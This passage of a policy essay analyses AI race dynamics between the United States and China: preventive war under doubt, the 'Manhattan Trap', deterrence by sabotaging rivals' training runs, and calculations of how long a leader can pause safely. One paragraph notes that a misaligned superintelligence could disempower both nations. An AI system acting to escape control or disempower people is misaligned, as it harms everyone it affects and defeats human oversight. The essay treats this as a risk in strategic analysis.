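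Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the early atomic bomb projects, one of their examples, as a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily to develop one quickly. But the war also spread in those years and fear of Germany grew, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from greater certainty.

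They also suggest that secrecy helped South Africa build nuclear weapons without setting off a race, whereas the public launch of Sputnik started one. These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. In particular, the American government had good forecasts before Sputnik but had given its own satellite a low priority.

A large lead does not always make a race safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are moderately hostile, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile, a wider gap can increase the danger because the follower has more reason to take that risk.

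Competition in AI has not been very decisive so far. Chinese companies have stayed about seven months behind for years without being driven out of the market, and no single release has ended the contest. If that continues, publishing accurate measurements of both sides' models is probably safer than keeping them secret. Publishing them might become more dangerous if governments came to believe that the race was close and that the first to automate AI research would win outright.

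### When does doubt lead to war?

A state that expects to fall behind may attack before its rival's new weapon is ready, which scholars call preventive war. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that this depends on what the state can see. If it can see every decision to build new weapons, the threat of attack is enough to deter the rival, and peace holds. If the rival can build in secret, it may try to finish the weapon before anyone can stop it. Other states know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

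They also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. An effective threat deters most countries from arming, but the state making the threat cannot see that it has worked. If that state also expects to lose little by attacking, it may attack without finding out. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is consistent with this, since Iraq had no nuclear programme by then.

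Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model how the problem changes over time. An early attack may prove unnecessary, so the observing state watches the programme and waits until the weapon seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the observer finds out. Even if everyone behaves rationally, the weapon can arrive as a surprise, as the Soviet bomb did in 1949, or the observer can attack a programme that was not close to success.

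Better intelligence does not always help in this model. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* says that improved intelligence, sabotage and missile defence can discourage one country from seeking a nuclear weapon and encourage another. For example, sabotage might make an attack less urgent, and a government that no longer feared one might be more willing to start a programme.

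By contrast, *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on shifts in military power, finds that many models predict too much war because they assume states can foresee how power will change. In practice, states have to estimate those changes from past and present capabilities. A government that isn't sure its rival will become much stronger has less reason to start a costly war now.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of doubt. Doubt about whether a rival has a secret project makes an attack more tempting, while doubt about how much the project will change the balance of power makes it less tempting. Governments have both kinds of doubt about AI, because a rival might be training a model in secret and nobody knows whether that model would be militarily decisive.

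### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing. He argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that democracies have to get it first.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumption about military advantage for the sake of argument and conclude that racing defeats its own purpose. If the American project is poorly secured, China can keep pace by stealing its research and models. If security is good enough to keep spies out, China faces the prospect of permanent military inferiority and may start a war by attacking the data centres before the project succeeds.

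They consider three ways out. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but they doubt it could hide the construction, electricity use and staff of such a large project. Or China might hold back because it thinks it can win. But that requires a close race, in which the American lead would be too small to leave time for safety.

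Both parts of the dilemma are too absolute. Theft may not close the whole gap, because a thief may get an old model or lack the chips to use a new one. A government that fails to steal a model also won't necessarily attack a nuclear power. Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence was near and would be decisive, and that a limited strike would stay limited. With partial security, the United States might keep some of its lead while China remained confident enough not to attack. The argument is right that good security has a drawback, because a rival with less information may assume the worst.

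The political scientist Sam Winter-Levy and the lawyer Nikita Lalwani question the military assumption, arguing in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI is unlikely to make a state confident that it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Nobody can rehearse a first strike against the actual target, and some command bunkers are hundreds of metres underground. An attack that is 95% effective against 300 warheads leaves 15. They think cyberattacks on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are the more plausible danger. If they are right, a rival has less reason to start a war over an AI lead, and the leading state has less to gain by racing.

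Strategy games provide some evidence for the Manhattan Trap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which players represented governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, and in many races the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. But the rules and the facilitators' expectations shaped what the players did, and attacking an imaginary country has no real consequences. The games therefore show that this sequence is easy to imagine, but not that it is likely.

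As an alternative, Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement not to build superintelligence. They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* points on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the state should hold back if *p* is above about 11%. On these numbers, even very unreliable verification would be enough. But if racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%, and at more than 10 points each side would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about how much racing alone is worth,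 which can't be determined from the model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that rival states should deter each other from seizing an AI monopoly. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for superintelligence, others can covertly corrupt its training runs and, if that fails, attack its power supplies or data centres. Knowing this should deter every state from trying. The three think this already describes the current situation, and they combine deterrence with economic competition and efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

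The threat only works if a state can tell how far its rival has got. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether it is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman, who are optimistic about verification, accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing. In the 1940s American analysts knew how much calcium the Soviets were buying for their bomb project, but still misjudged by years when the bomb would be ready.

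A simple calculation shows what imperfect intelligence would do to such a threat. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is within six months of superintelligence. The intelligence service detects this 80% of the time if it is true, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time if it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival really is close is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong more often than right. If it waited for stronger evidence, it might act too late. These numbers are invented, but the problem will be serious whenever the dangerous condition is rare and false alarms are common.

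IAPS expects China to monitor American progress closely. It also notes that a misaligned superintelligence could disempower both China and the United States. For China, an American project that goes out of control is no better than one that succeeds, so China has two reasons to intervene.

Security creates another difficulty for the proposal. Someone who can break into a developer's network to corrupt a training run can often copy the model too, so a developer that shuts out thieves also makes it harder for rivals to sabotage it covertly. That leaves rivals with more violent options, such as missile strikes on data centres. Such strikes would be much more likely to start a war than covert cyberattacks, so a deterrent that depends on missiles would be far more dangerous.

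The threat may have some value even if it is unreliable. A government that sees a moderate chance of sabotage might prefer negotiation to a secret crash programme. But deterrence normally requires the target to know what will trigger a response. Nuclear powers could recognise a missile launch, whereas AI developers improve their systems continuously, and it is unclear which training run would warrant sabotage.

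### How long can a leader slow down?

The effects of doubt about a lead are easiest to see in a slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader estimates a 30% chance that its lead is four months, a 50% chance that it is seven months and a 20% chance that it is 12 months. The leader then stops development for six months while the follower continues at its normal pace.

The leader stays ahead only if its lead is 7 or 12 months, which has a probability of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. If there is also a 25% chance that theft erases the lead before the pause ends, whatever its size, the probability of staying ahead falls to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525.

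The average lead in this example is 7.1 months. A planner who used only the average would conclude that a six-month pause would still leave a lead of about a month, and would miss the 30% chance of losing the lead even without theft.

The result depends on each side's pace. If the leader works at a fraction *l* of its normal pace and the follower at a fraction *f*, a slowdown of *T* months shortens the lead by *T*(*f* − *l*) months.

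| Scenario | Lead lost | Chance of staying ahead | With a 25% chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops for 3 months | 3 months | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Leader stops for 6 months | 6 months | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Leader stops for 8 months | 8 months | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Leader works at half pace for 6 months | 3 months | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Leader stops for 6 months, follower slows to half pace | 3 months | 1.00 | 0.75 |
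| Leader stops for 6 months, follower speeds up by a quarter | 7.5 months | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both sides stop for 6 months | None | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Adding two months to the pause increases the danger to the leader far more than the first three months did, because the most likely lead is seven months. A real estimate would be smoother than these three values, but the danger would still rise fastest around the most likely lead.

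A follower that copies the leader may slow down when the leader pauses, which would make a pause safer, but it will not slow down at once. A Chinese company that is seven months behind has seven months of released American models to learn from, so it could continue at nearly full pace through a six-month pause. If it is only four months behind, it runs out of models to copy after four months. A company that could only copy would then be level with the leader and unable to pass it. In this example, the leader's 30% chance of falling behind would become a 30% chance of a tie, but its 70% chance of staying ahead would not rise.

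Chinese companies also do their own research, so a tie might not last. The leader could preserve its lead by delaying only the release of new models, but that would not address concerns about dangerous systems inside the laboratories, because development would not slow.

Theft may not erase the whole lead. If the thief gains only three months, the leader's probability of staying ahead after a six-month pause is 0.575 rather than 0.525. The difference is small because losing three months to theft and six to the pause still uses up the lead unless it was 12 months to begin with. Preventing theft helps more. If better security cut the chance of theft from 25% to 10%, the probability of staying ahead would rise from 0.525 to 0.63. A leader that expects to slow down therefore has good reason to secure its models first.

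Knowing the lead would help too. Without that knowledge, the leader can be sure of staying ahead only if it stops for less than four months and nobody steals anything. If it knew the true figure, it could stop for just under four, seven or 12 months, depending on the lead. That averages about seven months, which would nearly double the time available for safety work. Here one side uses what it learns to decide how long it can wait, whereas in the racing models shared knowledge can make both sides more reckless.

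A leader that can't find out the size of its lead in advance could slow down in stages. It might stop for three months, test the follower's newest models and then decide whether to continue. Those models show what the follower could do some time ago, so the leader would need to keep a margin. If it had to finish a six-month pause at least three months ahead, its chance of success would fall from 0.70 to 0.20, because only a 12-month lead would be long enough.

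The size of lead a leader needs depends on how it plans to use the time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better chips and methods make existing capabilities cheaper for everyone. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The largest developers normally use the same improvements to stay ahead, so they encounter dangerous capabilities first and have some time to build defences before others catch up. If they pause development, they lose part of that warning time, because the cost of matching them keeps falling.

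### The calls to slow down in 2026

These calculations help explain the disagreement over Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier. In the example above, if the reasonable precautions Amodei wants took three months, they would fit within every possible lead. The many years of slowdown that Eli Lifland thinks necessary would exceed them all, and two years would be too long even if the Chinese companies slowed to half pace.

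Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is small by comparison. It would leave the United States ahead in all three cases, and since other American companies did not have to stop, it may not have reduced the country's lead at all. Anthropic's position among those companies is less secure. If its lead over the nearest one were equally likely to be one, two or three months, a six-week delay would have only a two-thirds chance of leaving it ahead. A slowdown that covered every American company would remove this problem, and the lead over China would then limit how long the slowdown could last.

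An agreement with China would change the calculation more than any plausible improvement in measuring the lead. If both sides stop, the lead stays the same however long the pause lasts. The main danger is that one side cheats. Suppose China secretly continued at its normal pace, the United States discovered this after two months, and American developers needed another month to restart. The United States would lose three months of its lead and still be ahead in all three cases. Under such an agreement, the leader needs a lead longer than the time it takes to detect cheating and resume work, not one as long as the pause. It also needs to keep its models from being stolen in the meantime.
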